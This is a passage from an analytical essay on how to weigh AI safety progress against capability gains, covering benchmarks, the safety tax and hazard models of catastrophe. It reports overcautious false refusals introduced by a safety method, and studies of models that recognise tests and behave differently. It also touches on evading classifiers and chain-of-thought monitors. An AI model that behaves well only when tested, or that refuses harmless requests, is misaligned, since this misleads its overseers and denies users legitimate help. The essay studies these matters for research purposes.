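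MASK is the reverse case, in which scale doesn't help but a technique can. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B as it writes, which raised its honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 75.5%, 77.1% and 81.2%. Hendrycks and Mazeika's first step is to measure differences like these within a single model. Their second step would be to compare them with the same model's change on general capability tests.

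Ren and colleagues recognize that researchers can hold the model fixed, but doubt that they will keep doing so. Early metrics for robustness to corrupted images controlled for capability, but later work gradually moved away from them. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks with the control built in, such as calibration error, which leaves out the accuracy part of the Brier score.

A correlation between capability and safety scores also does not show that capability itself affects safety. Wang and colleagues found that capability–safety correlations within single organisations varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores differed in safety, so a company's training choices can create or hide a trend across the whole panel of models.

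### What a low or a high correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation with capability isn't evidence that a benchmark is good. Random numbers would have almost no correlation, though they measure nothing. A noisy test, a test of something trivial and a test that every model passes could all fall below their 40% threshold.

Some tests also count incompetence as safety. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Among 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score and the second-lowest GPQA score. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safe behavior from inability in eight agents that operate phones. General performance correlated at 91% with whether an agent produced any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 24% with whether that action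 was safe.

A benchmark with a strong negative correlation with capability can add almost as little to a comparison of models as one with a strong positive correlation. WMDP tests for knowledge useful in making weapons and counts ignorance as safety. Ren and colleagues conclude that it is not prone to safetywashing, since more capable models score worse. But the correlation on its biology questions is −87.5%, so they rank models in nearly the reverse of their capability order. WMDP is informative when someone tries to remove the dangerous knowledge from one model and leave the rest intact.

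A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant. False answers harm people whether or not larger models give fewer of them. Ren and colleagues' forum summary, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, only advises focusing on safety problems that scale doesn't solve. This advice concerns where extra research is most useful, and it assumes that the trend will continue and that the improvement from scale alone will be large enough by the time it matters.

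Ren and colleagues judged the benchmarks used in scalable oversight highly liable to safetywashing, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't fully check, and its researchers use hard question sets such as GPQA. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores correlate with capability when models answer the questions alone. An oversight experiment instead tests whether someone who doesn't know the answer can get it from a model that might mislead them. Researchers can rate a weaker supervisor and a stronger model on one scale by having them compete.

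### Capability scores below zero

The capability scores in the Safetywashing study can't serve as the denominator of a ratio because the study rescales each benchmark to a mean of zero. This puts the average model at zero, so 12 of the 26 chat models have negative scores.

| Chat model | Capability score |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 |
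| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 |

Capability rose by 2.96 points from Llama-2 7B, which scored −1.86, to Llama-3 8B. Dividing that gain by the starting score gives −159%, which wrongly indicates a fall. If both models scored 60 on a safety test, the ratio of safety score to capability score would be −32 for the older model and 55 for the newer one, though the newer model is more capable and no safer. Dropping Qwen-1.5 0.5B from the set would move the zero and change all the other scores. Ren and colleagues call the scores a comparative measure, not an absolute one, and like the Epoch index, they are at best on an interval scale. The study's correlations use only ranks, so the position of the zero doesn't affect them.

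### Ceilings and flawed tests

Benchmark percentages have a true zero, which makes them look like levels of capability or safety, but they also have a maximum. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). With scores that high, the test can barely distinguish the best models. The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, issued a corrected version with 43 problems in the tier instead of 50, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

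A nearly saturated capability benchmark inflates the ratio of safety progress to capability progress because scores have little room to rise. For example, a method might raise resistance to jailbreaks by 3 points and take a model from 97.0% to 97.6% on such a benchmark, giving a project ratio of 3/0.6, or 5. On a harder test, the same method might take the same model from 20% to 50%, giving a ratio of 3/30, or 0.1.

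Combining many benchmarks helps measure capability even after some of them saturate. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) measures saturation by how many frontier models score within 5% of a benchmark's ceiling, and by that measure three benchmarks in its data have saturated. Its combined capability estimate was still more than twice as precise for the strongest fifth of models as for the weakest fifth, because developers test frontier models on more benchmarks. It is doubtful that safety scores can be pooled in the same way. Wang and colleagues looked for a common component in their agent-safety and capability scores, and a standard check retained none, though 18 models are too few to settle the question.

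Safety tests reach ceilings as well. In one of Wang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, half of the models refused every request, and only averaging over three kinds of attack separated them. Near 100%, small differences in score can also mean large differences in failure rate. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines, where a system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9 percentage points, but it adds one nine and cuts failures tenfold. Small tests can't detect such a change. A model that refuses all of 50 forbidden prompts might still comply with up to 6% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

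The scoring rule can be at fault even when the questions are sound. R-Judge's headline figure is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records caught). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share π of records that really are unsafe, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π at 52.7%, this comes to 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Such problems are not rare. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that several of the most cited agent benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits.

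Safety scores have another weakness as measures of how safe a model is, because the same score can mean different things for different models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 may be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. Equal failure rates would not mean the two models were equally safe.

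### Models that recognise a test

All these scores rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation. It measures how well each model does this and how easily models can identify each safety test as a test. The second measurement helps in choosing between safety benchmarks, because a test that models rarely recognise is harder to pass by behaving well only when tested.

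Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled robots in simulated hazardous tasks. Their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones, in which they received feedback as they acted. Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole gap, and if the model suspected a test in half of its episodes, its measured unsafe rate would be 31.5%, compared with 39% in real use.

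Suspicion may not have caused the gap, though. An obviously dangerous request is easier both to recognise as a test and to refuse. Recognition can also make behaviour less safe. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably meant to pour a liquid for the evaluation, and it poured. Experiments that intervene directly have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested shifted its safety behaviour, by amounts and in directions that varied between models. It also cites work in which adding or deleting remarks about a test in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which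 kind of awareness they measure.

The error in safety scores may vary with capability, which would distort a comparison of the two. If models get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, and behave better when they recognise one, safety scores will rise with capability even if behaviour in use stays the same. The slope of safety on capability would then partly reflect test recognition. The measured benefit of a single safety technique can be inflated in the same way, because training on scenarios that resemble the test may teach a model to recognise tests as well as to behave safely. Discarding the episodes in which a model mentions a test would not fully correct for this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations picked up in training may make models act more safely without mentioning a test.

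## Safety measured by the capability it costs

Safety and capability scores are on separate scales, however good the tests are. The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, could avoid this problem by measuring safety by what developers give up for it. The EA Forum defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. That cost is lost capability, or the money and compute that could have increased capability, so safety and capability would be measured in the same unit.

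*pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea of an alignment tax and Paul Christiano with spreading the term. markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system eliminates all of its performance.

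Christiano distinguished paying the alignment tax from reducing it, in a 2020 talk to which EA Forum's *alignment tax* traces the idea. People can get the tax paid by persuading a developer to pay it or by helping several developers coordinate. They can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Safety research is mostly an attempt to reduce the tax, but safety spending can also rise without new knowledge because developers agree to pay more.

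### Three kinds of cost

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development cost, and delay. Leike, then at OpenAI, made a rough guess that aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3, and by late 2022 OpenAI could do them in about three.

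Leike measures lost performance in compute. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. A model that has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer has a tax of 100%. If a model has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 0.1 × 3, or 30%, rather than the 40% Leike gives, because the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway.

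The conversion works only if extra compute can restore the lost performance. If a model always refuses a harmless request, for example, asking it a hundred times won't produce an answer.

### The tax as a function of capability

People sometimes speak of solving the alignment problem, as if safety spending could then stop, and sometimes of paying a constant tax forever. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, fits both ideas into one picture by letting the tax vary with capability. A dangerous technology at capability level C needs some level of safety, S(C), to avert the risk. He measures both levels by inputs, such as dollars or researcher-months, using the amount of work that one would expect to need to reach them. The tax is then

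tax(C) = S(C) / C.

This has the same form as the level ratio, except that S is the safety the technology needs rather than the safety the field has. The level ratio had no sensible threshold, and the tax function would provide one.

Cotton-Barratt uses logarithmic axes because spending can differ by orders of magnitude between eras of a technology. With a constant tax t, safety spending S is t times capability spending C, so log S = log C + log t. Every constant tax is then a 45-degree line, and a higher tax is a higher line. A problem that people can solve once for $100 million is instead a horizontal line, and its tax falls from 10% when capability spending is $1 billion to 0.1% when it is $100 billion. Many problems combine the two patterns. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they always make transmission slightly less efficient.

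Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical technology to start low, peak and then settle at a steady level. Weak technologies need little protection, and a mature one needs only the upkeep of known safeguards. In between, developers also have to do the research that finds those safeguards. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether the world can coordinate to meet the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles. For AI, he suspects the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

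By this measure, safety progress is a fall in the curve showing how much capability is lost to make systems safe. For example, a project might find a way to make a hypothetical technology's current systems safe with less loss of capability.

| Total capability spending | Safety spending needed | Tax | Tax after the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.05 billion | 5% | 5% |
| $10 billion (now) | $4 billion | 40% | 10% |
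| $100 billion | $200 billion | 200% | 200% |
| $1,000 billion | $300 billion | 30% | 30% |

Anyone who measures the tax on current systems will find a fourfold improvement, but the peak is still 200% because the new method stops working on stronger systems. This is realistic, since Leike expects the techniques that align today's models to fail at some point on more capable ones, particularly on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. The project may even make coordination harder in one respect, because the tax now has to rise twentyfold to reach the peak instead of fivefold. However, developers could spend the $3 billion they saved on preparing for it.

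The slope of the curve gives the exchange rate k. Between $10 billion and $100 billion, before the project, each extra dollar of capability needs 196/90, or about 2.2, extra dollars of safety. At the start of the table the rate is far lower. But drawing the curve requires guessing how much safety will be enough at levels of capability that nobody has reached. The remaining-work ratio needed the same guess to set S\*, and the curve needs it at every point.

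Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, one for each level of risk people will tolerate. A 40% tax might keep the risk below one level and a 150% tax below a stricter one. The contours lie close together when people understand a problem well and far apart when they have little idea how hard it is, as may be the case with AI. When the contours are far apart, we can infer little about the remaining risk from the tax that developers will accept.

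Measuring by inputs also blurs Christiano's distinction between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. Total safety spending includes both research and the cost of applying safeguards, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, so money spent on reducing the tax counts as paying it. The curve can fall only if past research is treated as a sunk cost.

### The tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive the performance tax from a model's internal workings. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, which we can think of as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, and that each capability corresponds to the direction in which a small shift improves it fastest. The capability directions together span a region called the capability subspace.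 If v is an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction, and P projects it onto the capability subspace (casts its shadow there), the tax rate is

τ = ‖Pv‖².

With a single capability, the projection's length is the cosine of the angle between the safety and capability directions, and the tax rate τ is the square of that cosine. At 90 degrees, τ is 0. At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so τ is 0.25.

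Training can shift the model's representations by at most a distance B. If the shift must leave capability unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is B × √(1 − τ). When the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, this is 0.87B, so fully protecting capability reduces the maximum safety gain by only 13%.

However, squaring the cosine removes its sign, which shows whether capability rises or falls. Young describes a rate near 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability. But in Young's equations, a shift of length B along the safety direction changes capability by B × cos α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions, so capability falls only when the angle is above 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, the tax rate is 0.25 and capability rises by half a unit for each unit of safety. At 120 degrees, the rate is also 0.25, but capability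 falls by half a unit for each unit of safety. The rate therefore measures how far safety and capability are entangled, but not whether a safety gain raises or lowers capability.

Young reports no experiments. The theory fits several earlier findings, but Young doesn't count them as evidence, because other models with an adjustable trade-off would fit them too. The paper instead proposes measuring the directions before safety training, computing a rate for each task, and checking whether the tasks with the highest rates lose the most capability. It also predicts that in larger models the tax will shrink for tasks such as arithmetic and translation, where the overlap with safety is accidental, but persist for persuasive writing and chemistry, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm.

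The theory assumes that concepts are straight-line directions, and it holds only for small shifts and average behaviour, whereas attackers look for the worst case. Young also takes the safety direction as given. If that direction captures refusing forbidden requests, for example, a low tax means that a model can refuse them with little loss of capability, whether or not refusals are the kind of safety that matters.

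### What researchers have measured

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. They used two sets of examples. SafeChain responses include a long chain of reasoning, while DirectRefusal responses are a short fixed thought and a refusal. They measured capability by average accuracy on three maths and science benchmarks, and safety by the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

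| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, while DirectRefusal lowered it by 31 points but met a stricter standard of safety. SafeChain lost 0.24 points of accuracy for each point it took off the harmful score, and going from its standard to DirectRefusal's lost 0.79 points for each further point. The two standards are two contours of Cotton-Barratt's graph at a single level of capability. A loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain in safety. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

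Researchers have since tried to reduce this safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions methods that use shorter chains of reasoning or freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier methods still left a slight loss of capability.

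Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAVeR²* to have effectively eliminated the safety tax. At each training step, they compare the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change, which is broadly in line with Young's theory. On three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average safety scores rose by 28 to 52 points. Average scores for maths, coding and knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. The paper defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no fall, so the tax was 0, 0.7 and 0 points.

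Three things make the result less impressive. First, the average hides uneven effects. On the middle model, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Second, the method also trains the model on maths and coding problems, which the original model didn't get. A fair baseline would be the same model with that extra training but no safety training, and the tax could be higher against it. Third, false refusals rose from 4.7% to 22.3% on harmless prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones, even after training to prevent such refusals. This makes the model less useful, but a tax defined on maths and coding scores doesn't include it.

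OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures what developers give up to make a model easier to monitor. Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch misbehaviour, and it works better when the model reasons for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute or slightly lower capability a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability only on maths, science and coding.

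### Spending heavily on a few tasks

The tax can look prohibitive because people imagine it on every task. Leike suggests that even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. But developers can reserve expensive safeguards for dangerous tasks. Suppose that safeguards make a task ten times as expensive and that 1% of tasks need them. If all tasks are the same size, the total cost is

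0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09,

which is 9% more than before. Applying the same safeguards to everything would add 900%.

If a safety measure multiplies the compute needed for some tasks by m, and those tasks normally use a fraction f of all compute, total compute rises by f × (m − 1). The fraction has to be a share of compute, not of tasks. For example, if m is 10 and the dangerous 1% of tasks are long projects that use 20% of the compute, the increase is 0.2 × 9, or 180%. Screening every task to find the dangerous ones adds to this.

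*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's original misuse classifiers, which guard against requests for help with weapons, increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which one classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second, better classifier. The first used about a third as much compute as the second. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the compute needed to run the better classifier on all traffic, and the initial screening accounted for 77% of that total.

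Cunningham and colleagues' final system screens traffic with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the protected model has already produced, which takes almost no extra compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to a full classifier, and the system used 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra compute and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries, down from 0.38% for the original system. The drop in refusals is smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' own table, where their version of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of traffic.

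This is the clearest measured fall in a safety tax, provided the safety standard was maintained. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system therefore looks at least as strong as the old one, but the evidence for a lower safety tax is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. The safeguards also cover only a narrow danger that a classifier can learn to recognise. A model pursuing a hidden goal might do its damage in a task that looked routine, where selectively applied safeguards would miss it.

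Leike describes a case in which even a 1,000% tax is affordable. If using AI for alignment research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget, the tax would raise this to only 11%. Such research doesn't compete for customers, so he thinks delay matters more there than lost performance.

### Negative taxes

Safety work sometimes improves a product. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may make a model less useful. Still, the instruction training gave customers a better model, so its performance tax was negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* excludes such cases by definition, since it states that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance.

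A negative tax is ideal for adoption, because even a developer with no interest in safety will use the method, but it is a warning sign for differential progress. If safety training makes a model 10% better at useful work, the tax is −10%, and that capability gain belongs in the denominator of the project ratio. Hendrycks and Mazeika's cautious researcher, who avoids improving general capability, would prefer a method with a tax near zero. Sun and colleagues clip the tax at zero, which makes a method with a −10% tax look equal to one with no tax.

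### Where the common unit runs out

The tax measures the burden of safeguards in the same unit as capability. If two methods meet the same standard on the same model, the one with the lower tax loses less capability, so we can compare them without an exchange rate between safety and capability. The tax is also a better measure of progress than money spent, because a wasted grant doesn't lower it.

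The tax measures the capability lost to a safeguard but not the value of the safety gained. Suppose that one safeguard has a tax of 1% and another a tax of 20%, and that the second stops more attacks. Choosing between them requires putting a value on the attacks stopped, which the tax seemed to make unnecessary. Similarly, the accuracy scores in Huang and colleagues' results don't show whether cutting harmful answers from 31% to 1% justifies losing 24 points of accuracy. That depends on which answers count as harmful. Their example of a harmful answer is a model correctly supplying a Spanish swear word. A developer who trained a model to withhold swear words would incur a tax but gain very little protection from catastrophe.

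The standard therefore has to capture everything that was hard to measure about safety. As with compute saved, it also has to mean the same thing when the model changes. People can state such a standard for today's classifiers and test it roughly, but no one can yet do so for a system more capable than its overseers, which is where Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak.

The tax also covers only the system that uses the safety technique, while a project's ΔC includes its effects on everyone else. If a laboratory publishes a safety technique with a 1% tax and other developers use it to train stronger coding models, the tax stays at 1% however much they gain. Even just reducing the tax frees resources. When Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%, the compute needed to serve a protected model fell by about 18%. The tax would be the same whether the saving went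 to more safety research, lower prices or training the next model.

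## Estimated risk reduction

The safety tax measures what developers give up to use a safeguard, but not how much danger the safeguard removes. Beckstead used the probability of catastrophe to compare the risk that safety research removes with the risk that faster AI adds, but both figures were single guesses. Economists have since built models in which risk depends on safety and capability, so the models' parameters determine how much safety progress offsets a given gain in capability.

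### Hazard and cumulative hazard

If each of two years carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, the risk over both is 75% rather than 100%, because the second year's risk applies only if the world survives the first. Modellers therefore work with the hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet.

Call the hazard λ. The chance of surviving a very short time dt is 1 − λdt, which is almost exactly e^(−λdt). Multiplying these chances over a longer period adds their exponents. The chance of surviving the whole period is therefore e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the hazard summed over time. The probability of catastrophe is

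P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a risk P of about 11%. Since H = −ln(1 − P), a 50% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.693 and a 75% risk to 1.386, exactly twice as much. Lowering H always lowers P, so a project is net-positive if its safety results remove more cumulative hazard than its capability results add.

### Exponents as an exchange rate

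Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) models a society that divides its scientists between consumption and safety. The hazard takes the form

hazard = d × C^ε × X^(−β)

where C is total consumption, X is the output of safety work and d is a constant. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β sets how strongly safety work lowers it. In an application to AI, C would be capability.

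Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the growth rates then satisfy

growth of hazard = ε × growth of C − β × growth of X.

The hazard falls only if safety grows more than ε/β times as fast as capability in percentage terms. Inferring lower risk from faster percentage growth in safety therefore assumes that ε is no larger than β.

The project in the invented field raised safety by 10% and capability by 2%. If ε is 1.5 and β is 0.5, so that ε/β is 3, the project multiplies the hazard by 1.02^1.5 × 1.1^(−0.5), or 0.982. If ε is 2.5 and β is still 0.5, the same project raises the hazard by 0.2%. In the units of the project ratio, the exchange rate is

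k = (ε/β) × (X/C).

This is the field's level ratio multiplied by ε/β. The level ratio alone made a poor threshold because nothing connected it to danger. The exponents connect the two, if someone can estimate them.

The formula requires scales with a true zero for both C and X. Raising the capability scale to a power is harmless; replacing C with C², for example, just halves ε. But adding a constant to every score, as Epoch AI could do with its index, would change the form of the relationship. An analyst could use such an index by making the hazard proportional to e raised to a multiple of the score, because the added constant would then only change d.

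A falling hazard doesn't guarantee survival. If the hazard starts at 1% a month and halves every year, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.01 × 12/ln 2, or 0.173, and the total risk never exceeds 16%. If it falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is elapsed time, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

A newer version of the model, by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), separates risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress. As Gan summarises it, faster development can lower cumulative risk when stagnation isn't safe. The newer version treats technology as one-dimensional and studies its speed, so it has no separate dimension for safety research.

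### Safety knowledge in log-hazard units

Gan's model, the source of the learning multiplier, does have one. It covers a single frontier laboratory during the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 over that period, and the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard is

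λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where Ḟ is the speed at which capability rises and k(F) is a function, unrelated to the exchange rate k.

The term h(F) is the standing hazard (state hazard in the paper), which accrues every month that a model of capability F exists. The term k(F) × Ḟ is the step hazard, the danger of moving up to a stronger, unfamiliar model. Its total depends on how much capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. If a laboratory slows down, it spends more months exposed to the standing hazard but faces the same total step hazard before protection.

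S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured in log-hazard units. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard of every later model, and adding 1.39 quarters it. In Aschenbrenner's form, β × ln X corresponds to S. Gan sets S to zero at the start of the period. Because this zero is arbitrary, S is on an interval scale, and it is meaningless to say that safety knowledge has doubled.

The same unit can measure capability progress. If a project raises the bracketed part of the formula by 10%, it adds ln 1.1, or 0.095, to the logarithm of the hazard, and 0.095 units of safety knowledge cancel that increase. One unit of safety progress therefore offsets one unit of capability progress. The remaining problem is to determine how many units a given piece of research contributes.

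### Fitting the model to two judgments

Gan takes those values from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability is about 40%.

In cumulative hazard, these judgments are 1.386 and 0.511. Gan interprets the safer regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share of compute and the stock of compute stops growing. If a month of safety research adds σ to S, the judgments require

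0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

The first term is the hazard from waiting, because the model that exists at the start already has a hazard of 0.00235 a month. The second is the cumulative hazard of proceeding at full speed after a year of extra learning. Solving for σ gives 0.0861. At that value, a year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it to a cumulative 0.493, and waiting adds 0.018.

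A month of safety research at the usual share reduces all later hazard by 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3%, so halving the hazard takes about eight months.

Gan assumes the shapes of h and k. Half of the full-speed hazard is standing hazard and half is step hazard, and three-quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range. Since AI research speeds up as models improve, the laboratory covers that upper half in the last three months.

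### The break-even at a fixed date

The numbers in Gan's model imply how much extra capability a month of safety research offsets, though Gan doesn't state this break-even point.

Before any protection from safety knowledge, the standing hazard rises from 0.00235 a month at the bottom of the capability range to 2.82 at the top. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, the chance of catastrophe within a month is 94%.) The rise is a factor of 1,200, or 7.09 log-hazard units. A month of safety research supplies 0.086 of those, so on average it offsets a move of

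0.086 / 7.09 = 1.2%

of the capability range. In the model, AI research at the top of the range is ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same compute, so 1.2% of the range corresponds to a model that speeds up research by about 3%.

A month of research offsets about 1.0% of the capability range in the lower half and 1.6% in the upper half, because the logarithm of the standing hazard rises more steeply in the lower half. Capability advances much faster than this. At full speed, it covers about a quarter of the whole range in the last month alone, which multiplies the unprotected standing hazard by about 3.6.

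The calculation is a version of the remaining-work ratio with specific finishing points. Keeping the hazard at its starting level across the range takes 7.09 units of safety knowledge. A regulator who accepts more hazard needs less. The cap that Gan studies, 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, requires at least ln(2.82/0.0492), or 4.05 units, by the top of the range. A month of research is then 2.1% of the necessary safety work and keeps pace with 2.1% of the capability range. In earlier examples, S\* was a guess about how much research would make a system safe. Here it depends on a tolerable level of hazard, which a regulator can at least state and defend, and on an estimate of h at the top of the range, which is as hard to defend as before.

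The fixed-date break-even suits a monthly cap because it describes the hazard in a single month. It leaves out step hazard and how long the danger lasts.

### The break-even at a fixed capability level

The alternative is to compare the two futures when they reach the same capability. A project that speeds up capability research makes every later level arrive sooner, with less safety knowledge in place. Suppose its safety results are worth u months of ordinary safety research, and its capability results bring each later level forward by τ months. At any later level, the change in safety knowledge is

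u × σ − τ × σ = (u − τ) × σ.

The project therefore lowers the hazard at each level if u is greater than τ. The productivity σ cancels, so a researcher can compare u with τ, both measured in months, without knowing whether a month of safety research removes 8% or 0.8% of later hazard.

The cancellation assumes that safety research is equally productive at all the dates involved, that knowledge keeps its value as models get stronger, and that the project's results can replace learning that happens as time passes. Gan tries variants in which productivity triples over the period and half the knowledge acquired at the start is lost by the end. If both held, a month of research at the start would be worth only a sixth of a month at the end, and a project that produced early knowledge and shortened the final stretch would need u to be six times τ. The last assumption is doubtful for research that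 needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra researchers can't shorten.

The third assumption is that waiting is safe. Gan comes closest to this break-even with a formula for the value of a month's delay, σ × A − w, where A is the cumulative hazard still to come and w is the standing hazard of the current model. If arriving τ months sooner costs τ × (σ × A − w), a project breaks even at

u = τ × (1 − w / (σ × A)).

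The productivity cancels only if w is zero. The table applies the formula to the full-speed scenario.

| Month | Hazard that a month's delay removes (σ × A) | Hazard it adds (w) | Safety research needed to offset arriving one month sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.98 months |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.83 months |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.43 months |
| 15.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 | none |

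Early in the period, the simple rule is nearly exact. After month 15.9, a delay adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. This result applies to a short delay after which the laboratory resumes the same path, and it assumes that the danger ends when capability reaches the top of the range. Gan justifies this assumption by arguing that a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the assumption is doubtful, the last two rows deserve less weight.

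A project can pass one break-even test and fail the other. Suppose a project's safety results are worth one month of research, and it advances capability by 2% of the range. At the start of the period, 2% is about a month and a half of progress, so the project fails both tests. Near the end, 2% is about two days of progress. The project then easily passes the fixed-level test, because it gains a month of knowledge and loses two days, but it still narrowly fails the fixed-date test. The fixed-level test is better for judging total risk because it counts the hazard at every capability level in the range, while the fixed-date test shows whether next month will be more dangerous.

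### The exchange rate between units of compute

In a paper on compute allocation, Gan calculates how the cumulative hazard, H, changes with each use of compute. The starting point is a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 14.8% to safety and the rest to customers. Moving one percentage point from customers to safety lowers H by 0.033, while moving one from customers to capability research raises it by 0.008. One point of safety compute therefore offsets about four points of capability compute, an exchange rate of about 0.25 points of safety compute per point of capability compute.

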